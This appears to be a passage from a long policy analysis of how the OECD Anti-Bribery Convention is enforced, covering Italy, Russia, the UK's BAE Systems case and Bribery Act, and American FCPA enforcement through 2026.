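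The group did not save this prosecution, since its statement came after Wilson-Raybould had refused to intervene and the press had made the affair a national scandal. But by then the Canadian statute contained the rule the group had long insisted on, which made the prosecutors' position easier to defend, and the group's attention may have discouraged the next attorney general from intervening. The case still ended without a conviction for foreign bribery.

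Canada, like Belgium, had improved its law more readily than its enforcement, which was still weak when the group evaluated the country again in 2023. The group adopted its follow-up to that evaluation at its plenary of 17–20 March 2026 (OECD, 2026), fifteen years after the review that had asked for more prosecutions.

### Italy's defences

In Italy, by contrast, prosecutors were active but the law let many defendants escape. In its annual report for 2022, the OECD (2023) praised Italy for significant enforcement that had grown since 2011, but warned that courts dismissed too many cases. The courts demanded detailed proof of the corrupt agreement and, contrary to Article 1, of the foreign country's law.

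The group also objected to two defences. One, called "effective regret", lets an offender escape punishment by reporting the crime and identifying another participant. This makes sense when an Italian company exposes an Italian official, because Italian prosecutors can put the official on trial. If the company names a foreign minister, they can seldom act against him, and both sides of the bribe go unpunished.

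The other defence is *concussione*, in which an official extorts money by threats and the payer counts as a victim. The group thought Italian courts accepted this defence on too little evidence. A suspect could also use it to resist extradition by arguing that the payment was not a crime in Italy.

The follow-up report two years later found that Italy had fully implemented 18 recommendations, partially implemented 7 and not implemented 23. National Law Review's *Italy’s Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (2025), which quotes these figures, is a whistleblower advocacy article with a much harsher tone than the group usually takes. It quotes the report as finding that Italy had taken no steps on effective regret. Italy also supplied no new information on *concussione*. Some of the group's complaints about fines went back to 2011. Italy was one of three Parties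 that could not fine individuals for foreign bribery, and even a planned increase would have left the maximum fine for companies at €1.55 million or less.

Meanwhile, enforcement in Italy had collapsed, from 90 investigations between 2011 and 2022, or seven or eight a year, to only one new investigation in the following two years. The group's criticism is very unlikely to have caused this. One likely reason is that in March 2021 a Milan court acquitted the oil companies Eni and Shell in Italy's most prominent foreign bribery trial, over a Nigerian oil field. Prosecutors may have concluded that such cases were not worth bringing. The justice minister had reportedly also proposed shorter time limits for corruption cases, which would have made enforcement harder.

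It is less clear why Italy did not change the defences. They also apply to bribery inside Italy, so a change would affect many domestic cases and the lawyers and politicians who care about them, unless parliament wrote separate rules for bribery of foreign officials. Scandals helped bring about the French and Canadian reforms, whereas Italy's best-known case ended in acquittals, which gave critics of the case a reason to complain about the prosecutors rather than the law.

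### Why Russia is still under review

The Working Group's list of measures does not include expulsion. The question arose in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 8 March, the OECD (2022) announced that its Council had suspended Russia and Belarus from OECD bodies. The Working Group was a special case because Russia belonged to it as a Party to the Convention. Two weeks later, Coyle and Robertson (2022) reported in *OECD anti-bribery group seeks legal advice on Russian membership* that the group was taking legal advice because its rules did not allow it to remove a country against its will.

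In April the Council compromised by suspending Russia's participation in the group except for monitoring under Article 12, according to the OECD. Russia therefore remains a Party with the same duties as before, and the other Parties can still review it. The plenary record of March 2025 lists a Russian update among those postponed until June.

It was sensible not to expel the worst performers, because expulsion would release the exporters that the other Parties most want to restrain. Membership consists mostly of obligations. A country that left the Convention would lose some legal assistance from other Parties, but it would still benefit from cleaner markets. Its government would no longer have to explain why it let its companies bribe, and the remaining Parties could no longer question its prosecutors.

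Russia was already one of the slower members. According to the Anti-Corruption Portal, it spent more than six years in Phase 2 after an October 2013 report with 50 recommendations. The review at least gave the other Parties a chance to press for changes, which they would have lost if Russia had left.

There is an argument for going further than partial suspension. Reviews depend on co-operation, and a government at odds with most of the other Parties is unlikely to care about their criticism. Its continued membership may also make the group look powerless. But partial suspension already deals with the most awkward problem by preventing Russian officials from helping to judge other countries and hearing about their investigations.

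Partial suspension can also drive a country out. The Council of Europe's GRECO likewise barred Russia from voting and from discussing other countries' reports, but continued to monitor it. The Russian outlet Embassy Life complained that Russia could no longer take part in the monitoring and was only subject to it, and in 2023 Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe's criminal law convention on corruption. It could also withdraw from the OECD Convention.

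The group has more power over countries that have not yet joined. Every OECD member must join the Convention, and new Parties need the consent of the existing ones. Ukraine, which asked to join the Convention in February 2025 and also wants to join the OECD, therefore has a strong reason to improve its laws beforehand. Once a country is a Party, the group has to rely on the measures in the table.

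## The BAE Systems case and the United Kingdom's Bribery Act

In December 2006 Britain stopped a major foreign bribery investigation into its largest arms company, BAE Systems, because it feared how Saudi Arabia would react. Britain was a large exporter and one of the first states to ratify the Convention, so other governments would notice if it escaped criticism.

### How the investigation ended

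The case concerned Al Yamamah, a series of arms deals begun in 1985 under which BAE supplied Saudi Arabia with Tornado aircraft and support. For about three years after 2001, British authorities did not investigate serious allegations that BAE had paid bribes. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes complex fraud and corruption, opened an investigation in late July 2004. According to the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the report of a repeat evaluation, the Working Group's examiners had visited London shortly before. Their visit may have prompted the SFO to act.

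The High Court's *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008) gives the fullest account of what followed. In October 2005 the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents. BAE's solicitors asked the Attorney General, who is the government's chief legal adviser and supervises the SFO, to halt the case. They argued that if it continued, Britain would probably lose its largest export contract in a decade, a planned sale of Typhoon fighters to Saudi Arabia.

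The Attorney General's office asked ministers for their views and reminded them of Article 5, which forbids considering national economic interest or relations with another state. Ministers discussed both anyway, along with counter-terrorism, and suggested that Article 5 might not apply to an "early view" of whether a case was viable. An SFO lawyer replied that any big inquiry into defence contracts was likely to have economic and political consequences, and that the Convention would have no meaningful effect if prosecutors had to weigh them. In January 2006 the Attorney General let the investigation continue.

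That summer the SFO was about to get access to Swiss bank accounts. According to a newspaper report, Prince Bandar bin Sultan, a senior Saudi royal, then told Prime Minister Tony Blair's chief of staff to get the investigation stopped, or Saudi Arabia would cancel the Typhoon purchase and end co-operation on intelligence and diplomacy. The government did not deny this. The High Court accepted it for the purposes of its ruling, but noted that the prince had not been able to give his side. BAE has always maintained that Saudi Arabia approved any payments it made.

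Robert Wardle, the SFO's director, instinctively wanted to resist the pressure to drop the investigation. He met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times, and the ambassador told him that "British lives on British streets" were at risk. Wardle considered letting BAE plead guilty to limited charges, but at a meeting with the Attorney General on 11 December, Blair argued for ending the investigation altogether. Wardle announced on 14 December that it was over.

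### National security and the Typhoon contract

The SFO said it had acted to protect national and international security and had given no weight to commercial interests. There were good reasons to doubt this. In his letter to the Attorney General on 8 December, Blair put national security first but also mentioned the "critical difficulty" facing the Typhoon negotiations. Prince Bandar had recently spent a week in Paris discussing other fighter jets with President Chirac. In June 2007 Blair told reporters that continuing the case would have cost thousands of British jobs. Three months later Saudi Arabia signed a contract for 72 Typhoons worth about £4.4 billion.

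The OECD examiners also found that the SFO had never consulted the security services directly. The Attorney General appears to have done so only once, on the day of the announcement. The head of the service he consulted said that the Saudis might withdraw co-operation, but did not estimate how likely this was. Wardle relied mainly on the ambassador, who had also been involved in negotiating the Typhoon sale.

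Wardle himself was probably sincere. He had resisted the commercial arguments for a year. The Attorney General had offered him an easier reason to end the investigation by suggesting that the evidence was too weak, but the SFO would not accept this. His assistant director asked how they could defend the investigation if it led to another attack like the London bombings of July 2005.

Ministers' motives are harder to judge. They wanted both the intelligence and the aircraft sale, and the alleged threat covered both, so nobody can know whether Blair would have intervened over the intelligence alone.

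### Whether Article 5 allows a security exception

Two campaigning groups, The Corner House and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision in court. They argued that Article 5 has no exception for national security, so Wardle could not rely on one. The High Court rejected this argument because Article 5 leaves cases subject to each country's own rules, and the Working Group had not objected to British, Canadian and German rules that let prosecutors consider security. The judges also thought that a state's right to protect its citizens' lives was too fundamental for a treaty to remove without an explicit provision.

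The government argued that prosecutors could consider any damage to national security, even if it resulted from worse relations with another country. The judges saw that this would leave Article 5 with little effect. Countries share intelligence because they are on good terms, so a powerful country could protect its officials by threatening to stop sharing it. States that honoured the Convention would then lose business to those that used security as an excuse.

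The High Court preferred a narrower exception, based on the international law of necessity. A state could stop a case only if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". Britain would have struggled to meet this test, since the judges saw no evidence that anyone had tried to persuade Saudi Arabia to withdraw the threat. But the judges did not rule on Article 5. They admitted that their caution was "perhaps pusillanimous", but thought that only the Working Group could give the article one meaning for all the Parties.

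On 10 April 2008 the High Court judges ruled against the SFO on a different ground, holding that a prosecutor may yield to a threat only if there is no alternative. They contrasted the case with Britain's release of the hijacker Leila Khaled in 1970, when her organisation was threatening to kill hostages it already held. Saudi Arabia had not threatened to kill anyone. Its threat would have led to British deaths only if terrorists had planned an attack that Saudi intelligence knew about and deliberately kept secret.

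The SFO appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The Corner House's *Serious Fraud Office Appeal* (2008) reports that one of its grounds was that the Convention did not bind Wardle, the SFO's director, because Parliament had never made it part of British law. The Lords unanimously ruled for the SFO on 30 July. They held that Wardle had acted within his discretion in putting British lives ahead of an important investigation, according to New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008). The legal blog Head of Legal reports that Lord Bingham doubted a responsible official could have decided otherwise. Baroness Hale thought Wardle could have continued the investigation, but agreed that the choice was his.

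The Lords did not decide what Article 5 means. They found that it did not limit Wardle's discretion, partly because he had said he would have stopped the case even if doing so broke the Convention. This reasoning alarmed the OECD examiners, since a future director could say the same about an export contract. But the examiners also declined to interpret Article 5, because they thought a country report was the wrong place for it.

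They instead proposed a rule of procedure. Under it, prosecutors would examine a security reason for dropping a case especially strictly when forbidden reasons accompany it, and would demand more evidence the stronger the commercial interest. This would have forced Wardle to question the security services, but it does not settle what a prosecutor should do if the danger turns out to be real.

### The repeat evaluation of 2008

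The Working Group issued its first public statement on the case in January 2007. In March, the OECD (2007) announced that the group was still seriously concerned and would examine Britain again. The new evaluation also covered Britain's old bribery laws, which the group had criticised since 1999. The OECD's annual report for 2008 called the evaluation the group's "highest-profile examination yet".

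Britain did not fully cooperate with the examiners. It left many of the 125 questions in their questionnaire unanswered, including some about Al Yamamah. It also did not number its answers, so the examiners had to work out which questions it had skipped. In June 2007 Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007) criticised the government for publicly admitting that it had withheld key information from the group. The High Court noted that a British official's description of what the group was told in early 2007 did not mention an explicit threat.

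The campaigners' lawsuit filled many of the gaps. To defend itself, the government had to disclose letters and witness statements, and the examiners relied on them heavily. Without the lawsuit, they probably would not have seen the ministers' comments on Article 5 or Blair's letter.

The examiners came from Canada and France. France had an interest in the matter, since Prince Bandar had gone to Paris to discuss fighter jets. This could look like a conflict of interest, but a competitor also has good reason to ask hard questions, and the whole group had to adopt the report.

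The OECD Working Group on Bribery adopted its report on the United Kingdom on 16 October 2008. The examiners concluded that Britain had made too little effort to find an alternative to dropping the BAE case. For instance, they found no evidence that it had consulted its allies or considered raising the matter at the United Nations. They advised Britain to consider reopening the investigation if circumstances changed enough.

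The examiners found that Britain's rules on company liability were deficient under the Convention and that the uncertain status of Article 5 in British law was inconsistent with it. They expressed intensified "serious concerns" about the BAE decision but did not find that it breached the Convention. Campaign Against Arms Trade and The Corner House's *International Watchdog Criticises Cancellation of BAE Investigation* (2008) claimed that the report found Britain in breach, which overstates its conclusions on BAE.

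The group demanded a written report on new legislation for each of its meetings. It also warned that, without an effective law, business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully. Britain had already become more active by then. In August 2008 it had 24 open investigations and reported its first conviction for foreign bribery. The head of a small security company had paid £83,000 in bribes over a £210,000 contract in Uganda, and received a suspended sentence.

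### The settlements of 2010

American prosecutors began investigating BAE in 2007. In February 2010 the company announced settlements in the United States and Britain, neither of which included a conviction for bribery. In the United States, BAE pleaded guilty to conspiracy, including making false statements about its anti-corruption controls, and paid a $400 million fine. The American charges covered part of what Britain had stopped investigating and described payments to a Swiss account that BAE knew would very probably benefit a Saudi official.

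In Britain, BAE admitted failing to keep proper accounts of payments to an agent in Tanzania, where it had sold a radar system. The company agreed to pay £30 million. In December 2010 a judge set the fine at £500,000, and most of the rest of the £30 million went to benefit the people of Tanzania. The judge was surprised that the SFO had also promised not to prosecute BAE for other past offences. The British fine was roughly one five-hundredth of the American one, and the settlement did not cover Saudi Arabia.

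### The Bribery Act

Britain's existing laws dated from 1889 and 1906. The 1906 Act treated bribery as the betrayal of an employer by an employee or agent, so a company could argue that a payment was not a bribe if the official's superiors had approved it. This weakness worried the Attorney General in the BAE case, because it would have been very difficult to prove that the Saudi government had not consented. The Working Group considered such a defence contrary to the Convention.

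Companies were also hard to convict, because prosecutors usually had to prove that someone at the very top was guilty. Dawn's *UK slammed over laws to curb bribery* (2008) reported that Britain had not successfully prosecuted any company for bribery in the ten years since it ratified the Convention.

British governments had promised a new law since 2000. In 2001 Parliament extended the old offences to foreign officials but did not change their basic elements. A committee of both houses criticised a draft bill in 2003, and the government abandoned it in 2005 for lack of consensus. As late as 2007, Britain told the Working Group that its law complied with the Convention. It then referred the matter to the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms and had already called for a new law in 1998.

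The Commission published a draft bill in November 2008, and Parliament passed the Bribery Act on 8 April 2010, just before a general election. The Act makes it a specific offence to bribe a foreign official, and the consent of the official's superiors is no longer a defence unless the country's written law allows the payment.

The Act also makes a company guilty if anyone working on its behalf pays a bribe to benefit it, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. In the earlier example of the regional sales manager, Britain moved from something like country Y to country X. The Act is stricter than the Convention in some respects. It covers bribes between private companies, has no exception for small facilitation payments, and applies to foreign companies that do business in Britain.

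The new government had planned to bring the Act into force in April 2011. Companies complained that they did not know what counted as adequate procedures or whether they could still take clients to sporting events, so ministers postponed it while they finished their guidance. Mark Pieth, who still chaired the Working Group, publicly warned that British companies could be blacklisted. Ministers published the guidance in late March, reassuring companies about ordinary hospitality, and the Act took effect on 1 July.

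### What moved Britain

Peer review worked slowly. The Working Group asked for a proper law in 1999, 2002 and 2005, and got one small amendment and several consultations. Still, the government had to keep answering for the delay. It published the results of a consultation shortly before one Working Group deadline, and in October 2008 the Lord Chancellor wrote to the group's chair to promise a draft bill. The Bribery Act eventually corrected the two faults the group had complained about most.

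The Law Commission deserves much of the credit for the Act's content. It had called the old law "uncertain and inconsistent" before the Convention took effect, so the demand for reform was partly domestic. The government may have referred the subject to the Commission again to gain time, but the Commission produced a text that all the main parties could support.

The American settlement cannot have caused the Act, because the bill had been before Parliament since November 2009. The investigation behind the settlement may have helped the bill pass a little by reminding companies that foreign prosecutors could act when British ones did not. Many large British companies already had to obey the FCPA, so a strict law at home was less of a change for them.

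The campaigners lost their lawsuit but gave the press and the examiners evidence that the government would have preferred to keep private. The Lords' ruling made clear that the courts would not enforce the Convention unless Parliament told them to.

Concern for Britain's reputation grew. Lawyers quoted in New Law Journal's *Decision right, message wrong* (2008) thought the Lords' ruling had damaged it further, and the group's warning about extra checks gave exporters a financial reason to care. However, companies were not the Act's most reliable supporters, since business pressure also delayed it.

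The group's persistence probably had the most influence on what Britain changed, with the scandal mainly affecting the timing. According to Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008), years of inaction had provoked the repeat evaluation, but the BAE decision had particularly "incensed" other governments. Britain needed to show that it still took the Convention seriously. Passing a new law was a much easier way to do so than resuming the case, because the law would apply only to future bribes and would not offend Saudi Arabia.

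| What the group or its examiners wanted | What Britain did |
|---|---|
| A clear foreign bribery offence | Passed one in 2010 |
| Effective liability for companies | Created a new offence in 2010 |
| No need for the Attorney General's consent to prosecute | Gave the decision to senior prosecutors, for offences under the new Act |
| Article 5 binding in every case | Put it in guidance for prosecutors, but not in the Act |
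| More independence for the SFO's director | Left the Attorney General able to dismiss the director |
| Consider reopening the Saudi case if circumstances changed | Never reopened it |

Britain mostly yielded to pressure over the rules for future cases, but it kept its freedom to intervene in sensitive ones. The embarrassment evidently did not outweigh a £4.4 billion contract and intelligence from Saudi Arabia.

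Other governments might have concluded that they could do the same. In June 2008, the chair of Transparency International warned in its *Mixed messages on fighting foreign bribery, says TI report* (2008) that countries enforcing the rules would have less and less reason to continue unless the others enforced them too.

### British enforcement since 2011

Hatchard (2017), in *How Well Are We Doing?*, reviews Britain's next two evaluations. The Working Group made 35 recommendations in 2012, and Britain had fully implemented 18 of them two years later. The 2017 examiners praised the SFO's record but found that it still depended on the Treasury for extra "blockbuster" funding in large cases. Inspectors had found no sign that the government withheld this money for political reasons, but Hatchard objects that the arrangement allows interference and looks bad even if nobody abuses it. Britain also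 insisted that it was "inconceivable in practice" for an Attorney General to dismiss the SFO's director over a case, which was not very reassuring after the events of 2006.

From 2014 prosecutors could offer companies deferred prosecution agreements, which a judge must approve. The company pays a penalty and accepts conditions, and prosecutors drop the charges if it complies. In the largest early agreement, in January 2017, the engine maker Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million for misconduct that had earned it £258 million in gross profits.

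The Rolls-Royce agreement worried the examiners because the SFO had learned of the misconduct from internet posts rather than from the company. Hatchard asks when the SFO would prosecute anyone if it would not prosecute Rolls-Royce after decades of large bribes. An SFO official answered that the company had co-operated fully. Rewarding co-operation is a reasonable incentive for companies, but it did not lead to the punishment of those responsible, and in 2019 the SFO closed its investigation of individuals without charging anyone.

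Other large penalties followed. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay Britain €991 million as part of a settlement with three countries, and in 2022 a British subsidiary of the commodities trader Glencore was convicted of bribery in Africa and paid about £280 million. In 2021 another company pleaded guilty to corruption over a Saudi military contract for communications equipment. The case was much smaller than Al Yamamah. Because the conduct fell under the old law, prosecutors needed the Attorney General's consent, which took about two years. A jury later acquitted two men of bribery in the same case.

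Bonucci and Daniel report that in May 2026 Britain concluded its first deferred prosecution agreement for foreign bribery in five years. Glencore pleaded guilty during that period, so the gap between agreements understates Britain's activity, but one new agreement is weak evidence of a revival.

In March 2025 Britain also announced a taskforce with French and Swiss prosecutors. So far it has provided a framework for co-operation but no joint cases. Its members have no shared jurisdiction and must still send one another formal requests for evidence, such as the Swiss bank records that the SFO was about to obtain in 2006.

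## National enforcement and the role of American prosecutions

Britain has punished several large companies for foreign bribery, but 16 of the Convention's 46 Parties had not reported any sanctions by the end of 2024, according to the OECD. The other 30 had punished at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings and imposed 201 administrative or civil sanctions.

Over 26 years, this averages about 29 individuals and 12 companies a year, a small number for countries that account for over two-thirds of world exports. The pace has also slowed, as the Parties reported roughly 30 new criminal sanctions on individuals a year from 1999 to 2021 but only about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024. Part of the fall may be chance, because one case can produce several convictions, and courts were also catching up after the pandemic. But the 1999–2021 average includes the early years, when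 most of the laws were new and rarely used, so the fall from the busiest years was probably steeper.

Companies account for much of the growth since 2021, probably because more countries now let them settle without a trial. When prosecutors cannot prove a bribe, some charge a related offence instead, such as false accounting. By the end of 2024 the Parties had punished at least 96 individuals and 128 companies for such related offences.

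Governments supply these figures themselves. The totals are a fairly reliable minimum, but they do not show what share of bribes the authorities catch. They also count a case over a small company's bribes in Uganda the same as a billion-dollar settlement.

A few countries do most of the enforcement. Brewster and Dryden report in *Building Multilateral Anticorruption Enforcement* that American authorities started more than 379 FCPA cases between 2001 and 2015. Transparency International regularly rates countries by weighing their cases against their share of world exports. It put seven countries in its top category in 2018, four in 2020 and only two, the United States and Switzerland, in 2022. Denler (2022) finds in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments* that every Party has passed an anti-bribery law but a handful carry most of the burden of enforcing them.

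### Why governments pass laws but rarely use them

Brewster explains this gap by comparing the Convention with trade agreements. To keep a promise to lower a tariff, a government only has to stop charging the higher rate, and foreign exporters will notice if it doesn't. Stopping foreign bribery means controlling what private companies do in secret, which requires investigators, evidence from abroad and several years for each case. The treaty does not specify how much effort a government must make. Mexico, for example, has been a Party since 1999, but the OECD record of the March 2025 plenary notes concern that it had no foreign bribery investigations.

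Negotiators could have been more specific about enforcement. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, for instance, lists remedies that national judges must be able to order. But governments have been reluctant to accept treaty rules on how they spend their police budgets or which crimes their prosecutors should pursue first.

The costs of enforcement also fall on the country's own taxpayers and exporters, while every exporting country shares the benefits of a less corrupt market. Brewster adds that corruption probably falls in steps rather than gradually. If a minister can still find one company willing to pay a bribe, the honesty of the others may make little difference, so a government that makes a modest effort may see no result.

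Governments cannot easily punish another government that does nothing to enforce the convention. Transparency International's ratings are useful for embarrassing governments, but Brewster notes that they do not necessarily match what the treaty legally requires. A country would therefore have a weak legal basis for imposing trade penalties because of a poor rating.

Daniel Tarullo argued in *The Limits of Institutional Design* (2004) that good design could not make up for governments' weak motives. Monitoring helps governments that want everyone to stop bribing but fear that others will cheat. It has much less effect on a government that signed mainly to please the United States or its own voters, because the reviews will only record its inaction.

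Enforcement has spread further than Tarullo's or Brewster's argument would suggest, though both were right that most governments would be reluctant. Brewster counted only 13 countries, out of about 40 Parties, that had convicted anyone of foreign bribery by the end of 2012. Twelve years later, 30 of 46 had reported at least one conviction or sanction. The later figure includes civil and administrative penalties, so the real increase is somewhat smaller. Still, a good number of governments brought a first case. Peer review or a scandal at home may have prompted them. A rival explanation is that they feared American prosecutors would act first.

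### American cases against foreign companies

Besides American companies, the FCPA covers any company with shares listed on an American exchange and anyone who carries out part of a bribery scheme on American territory. Many of the world's large exporters meet one of these conditions. According to Brewster, the Justice Department brought fewer than three FCPA cases a year before 1998 and more than twelve a year afterwards. Some of the most expensive cases were against foreign companies.

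The German engineering company Siemens is the best-known example. In December 2008 it pleaded guilty to FCPA violations, and the American and German authorities together announced penalties of $1.6 billion, about half of which went to each country. Anti-Corruption Portal's *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases* (2026) traces co-ordinated settlements to this case.

The prospect of an American prosecution gives a government a financial motive to investigate its own companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company from country B could face $300 million in American penalties for bribery. If American prosecutors act alone, the whole sum leaves B. If B also investigates, at a cost of $20 million, the Americans halve their penalty and B's treasury collects the other $150 million. If the Americans don't prosecute, B gains nothing financially from a fine, which only moves money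 from the company to the treasury. With a 50 per cent chance of American action, investigating keeps an average of $75 million in the country, well above the cost. At 10 per cent, it keeps only $15 million, which is less than the cost, so a government that cares only about money will not investigate.

In *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011), the political scientists Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman tested whether American cases led other governments to enforce their own foreign bribery laws. Comparing countries, they found that a government was about twenty times more likely to do so once the United States had applied the FCPA to conduct involving that country.

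The true effect is probably smaller. Few countries had enforced their laws by then, so the estimate depends on a small number of cases. American prosecutors were also more likely to find evidence against companies from big exporting countries with an active press and capable police, and those countries were more likely to bring cases anyway. Munich prosecutors, for example, raided Siemens's offices in November 2006, two years before the company's American settlement. The American case added to what Siemens paid but did not prompt the German investigation.

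American pressure has also failed in some places. The Japanese trading house Marubeni pleaded guilty in the United States in 2014 over bribes in Indonesia and paid an $88 million fine. Japan nevertheless remained slow to prosecute, and the Working Group sent a technical mission to Japan in 2022. In the BAE case, an American investigation did not lead Britain to reopen its own.

The theory is still convincing for some countries, particularly France, where American fines on Alstom and other companies gave legislators a reason to act on years of criticism from the Working Group. Peer review and American prosecutions therefore probably worked better together than either would have alone, because the prosecutions made it worthwhile for governments to claim a share of a case and the reviews identified the laws they needed to do so.

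### How countries share a case

Siemens was the first of 31 such cases between 2008 and March 2026. The OECD's *How countries are joining forces to tackle cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that twelve countries took part, in various combinations, and punished at least 74 companies. The countries imposed more than $33.7 billion in penalties and confiscations, an average of over $1 billion a case. All but one of the 114 individual resolutions were settlements without a full trial, partly because prosecutors can control the timing of a settlement but not of a court's verdict.

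Countries usually announce their settlements at about the same time, as they did in 21 of the 31 cases. In the other ten, the country that settled later took account of what the earlier one had done. This coordination protects companies from paying twice for the same misconduct and gives countries with smaller enforcement budgets access to evidence they could not have collected alone.

The countries whose officials took the bribes have also become more involved. Since 2019, nearly 86 per cent of these cases have included at least one such country, and these countries were due to receive about $12.6 billion of the total. The OECD notes that countries that co-operated with the investigation got money back in every case. This gives a poor country a reason to hand over bank records, even if some of its own politicians oppose this. It also makes up for an omission in the Convention, which deals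 only with the companies that pay bribes.

According to the Anti-Corruption Portal, the United States took part in all 31 cases and accounted for about 58 per cent of the individual resolutions. Brazil had 15 per cent, Britain 7, Switzerland 6 and France 4, and the other seven countries together had roughly a tenth. These are mostly very large cases, in which American jurisdiction and resources matter most, so the American share of all foreign bribery cases is probably lower. But nobody knows how well the system would work without American prosecutors to co-ordinate it.

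In 2018, Brewster and Dryden expected the United States to gradually leave more foreign bribery cases to other governments as those governments prosecuted more. They compared foreign bribery with trade, where Washington had once punished other countries' barriers unilaterally. Its trading partners resented this and eventually agreed to a stronger dispute system in the WTO in return for less unilateral American action. Brewster and Dryden thought an international anti-corruption court was politically impossible, but they predicted a similar, informal bargain over bribery enforcement. The United States did step back from enforcement in 2025, but not as part of a bargain.

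### The pause of February 2025

Donald Trump had long disliked the FCPA. In a 2012 television interview quoted in Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update*, he called it a "horrible law" that put American businesses at a "huge disadvantage". Enforcement still remained robust during his first term, as WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) notes.

On 10 February 2025, three weeks into his second term, Trump signed an executive order that paused most FCPA enforcement for 180 days. In the order, quoted in the National Law Review, he claimed that prosecutors had "stretched" the law "beyond proper bounds" and thereby harmed American interests. Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (Winter 2026) reports that the attorney general had to write new guidelines that would "prioritize American interests" and "American economic competitiveness".

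The Justice Department issued the guidelines on 9 June, two months before the 180 days were up, and prosecutors could start new cases again. Mondaq's *A Guide For Foreign Companies After FCPA Pause* lists what they now have to weigh:

| Factor | Question for prosecutors |
|---|---|
| Cartels | Did the bribery help drug cartels or other criminal organisations, or use their money launderers? |
| American companies | Did it harm specific, identifiable American companies? |
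| National security | Did it affect areas such as critical minerals, ports or other infrastructure? |
| Seriousness | Were the bribes large, or did the suspects go to great lengths to hide them? |
| Foreign authorities | Is another country willing and able to prosecute? |

Prosecutors should also avoid cases about small courtesies and concentrate on guilty individuals. The head of the department's Criminal Division, or someone more senior, must approve every new investigation. This gives the decision to a political appointee, the kind of arrangement the Working Group has criticised in other countries, such as Poland.

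Some of these factors are unobjectionable. Most prosecutors would put large, well-hidden bribes ahead of a lavish dinner, and leaving a case to a capable foreign authority is what Brewster and Dryden had in mind. The factors about American companies and national security are more contentious. The guidelines, as quoted in JD Supra's *DOJ resumes FCPA enforcement with new guidelines*, link national security to American companies "gaining strategic business advantages". If security includes commercial advantage, a prosecutor can hardly consider the two separately.

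### American cases since the pause

The American authorities announced no new FCPA cases in the first half of 2025. They also dropped some prosecutions of individuals and released some companies early from their settlements, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2025). By the end of the year, the companies released early included ABB, Honeywell and Albemarle, and the Justice Department had ended the outside monitoring of Glencore.

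The department then resumed cases against companies on a small scale:

| Date | Company | Alleged bribery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Liberty Mutual, an American insurer | About $1.47 million to officials at six state-owned banks in India | No prosecution, but it gave up its profits |
| October 2025 | The parent of Smartmatic, which makes voting machines | Payments over election contracts in the Philippines | Charged, and contesting the charges |
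| November 2025 | TIGO Guatemala, owned by Millicom of Luxembourg | Monthly cash for members of Guatemala's Congress | Deferred prosecution, $118 million |
| March 2026 | Balt, a French medical device maker | Payments to a doctor at a French public hospital | No prosecution, but it gave up $1.2 million |
| July 2026 | Scoular, an American grain trader | More than $400,000 to Mexican border officials | Deferred prosecution, more than $10 million |

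Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) calls the 2025 total the lowest in many years. The sums in the table add up to about $130 million, less than a fifth of what Siemens alone paid the United States. The SEC, which enforces the FCPA against listed companies, brought no new cases between the start of 2025 and the summer of 2026, according to the summer edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

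Some of the cases fit the new priorities well. In Guatemala, a courier took duffel bags of cash for the legislators to the company's helipad, until a helicopter's emergency landing at a military base prompted an investigation. Later, some of the cash came from a drug trafficker. McBride explains in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* that the Scoular case also had a link to cartels, although the company's staff did not know about it. The Liberty Mutual case fits less well, which suggests that prosecutors still have some freedom to finish ordinary cases.

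Five cases are too few to tell yet whether the department favours American companies. Two of the five companies are American. One of them, Liberty Mutual, was treated leniently, but so was the French company Balt, and both had reported themselves.

Enforcement has eased less for individuals. In December 2025 a judge sentenced Carl Zaglin, a supplier of police equipment, to eight years in prison for bribing Honduran officials. Two other men were convicted at trial, one in December 2025 in a case about Mexico and the other in August 2026 in a case about Ghana. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports two guilty pleas that month.

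Most of these prosecutions, however, began long before the pause. American prosecutors charged the defendant in the Ghana case in 2020, and one of the men who pleaded guilty in October 2026 had spent years as a fugitive after his former employer settled in 2012. The number of new investigations would be a better guide to current policy, but prosecutors rarely announce them.

Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American enforcement and leadership. He co-ordinated anti-corruption policy at the State Department under President Biden, so he is defending a policy he helped to run. Justice Department officials, however, told a conference in December 2025 that enforcement was still active, and the head of the FCPA unit suggested that new cases against both individuals and organisations would follow in 2026. By July there had been one settlement with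 a company and one decision not to prosecute, which fits Nephew's account better than theirs.

### Whether the policy breaks Article 5

Article 5 of the Convention forbids prosecutors to consider national economic interest. Britain denied having done so when it dropped the BAE case, but Trump's order pausing enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act includes the aim to "Further American Economic and National Security" in its title. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) notes that the Justice Department had not generally considered economic interests when deciding whether to start a case, and that the United States had been a leading proponent of the Convention.

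The American government could argue in its defence that no prosecutor can pursue every case, and that it is normal to begin with those that have victims at home. Article 5 leaves prosecutors some discretion to do so. The guidelines also contain no instruction to spare a company because it is American. At the December conference, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the department would act against foreign corruption that harms American interests, whatever the offender's nationality.

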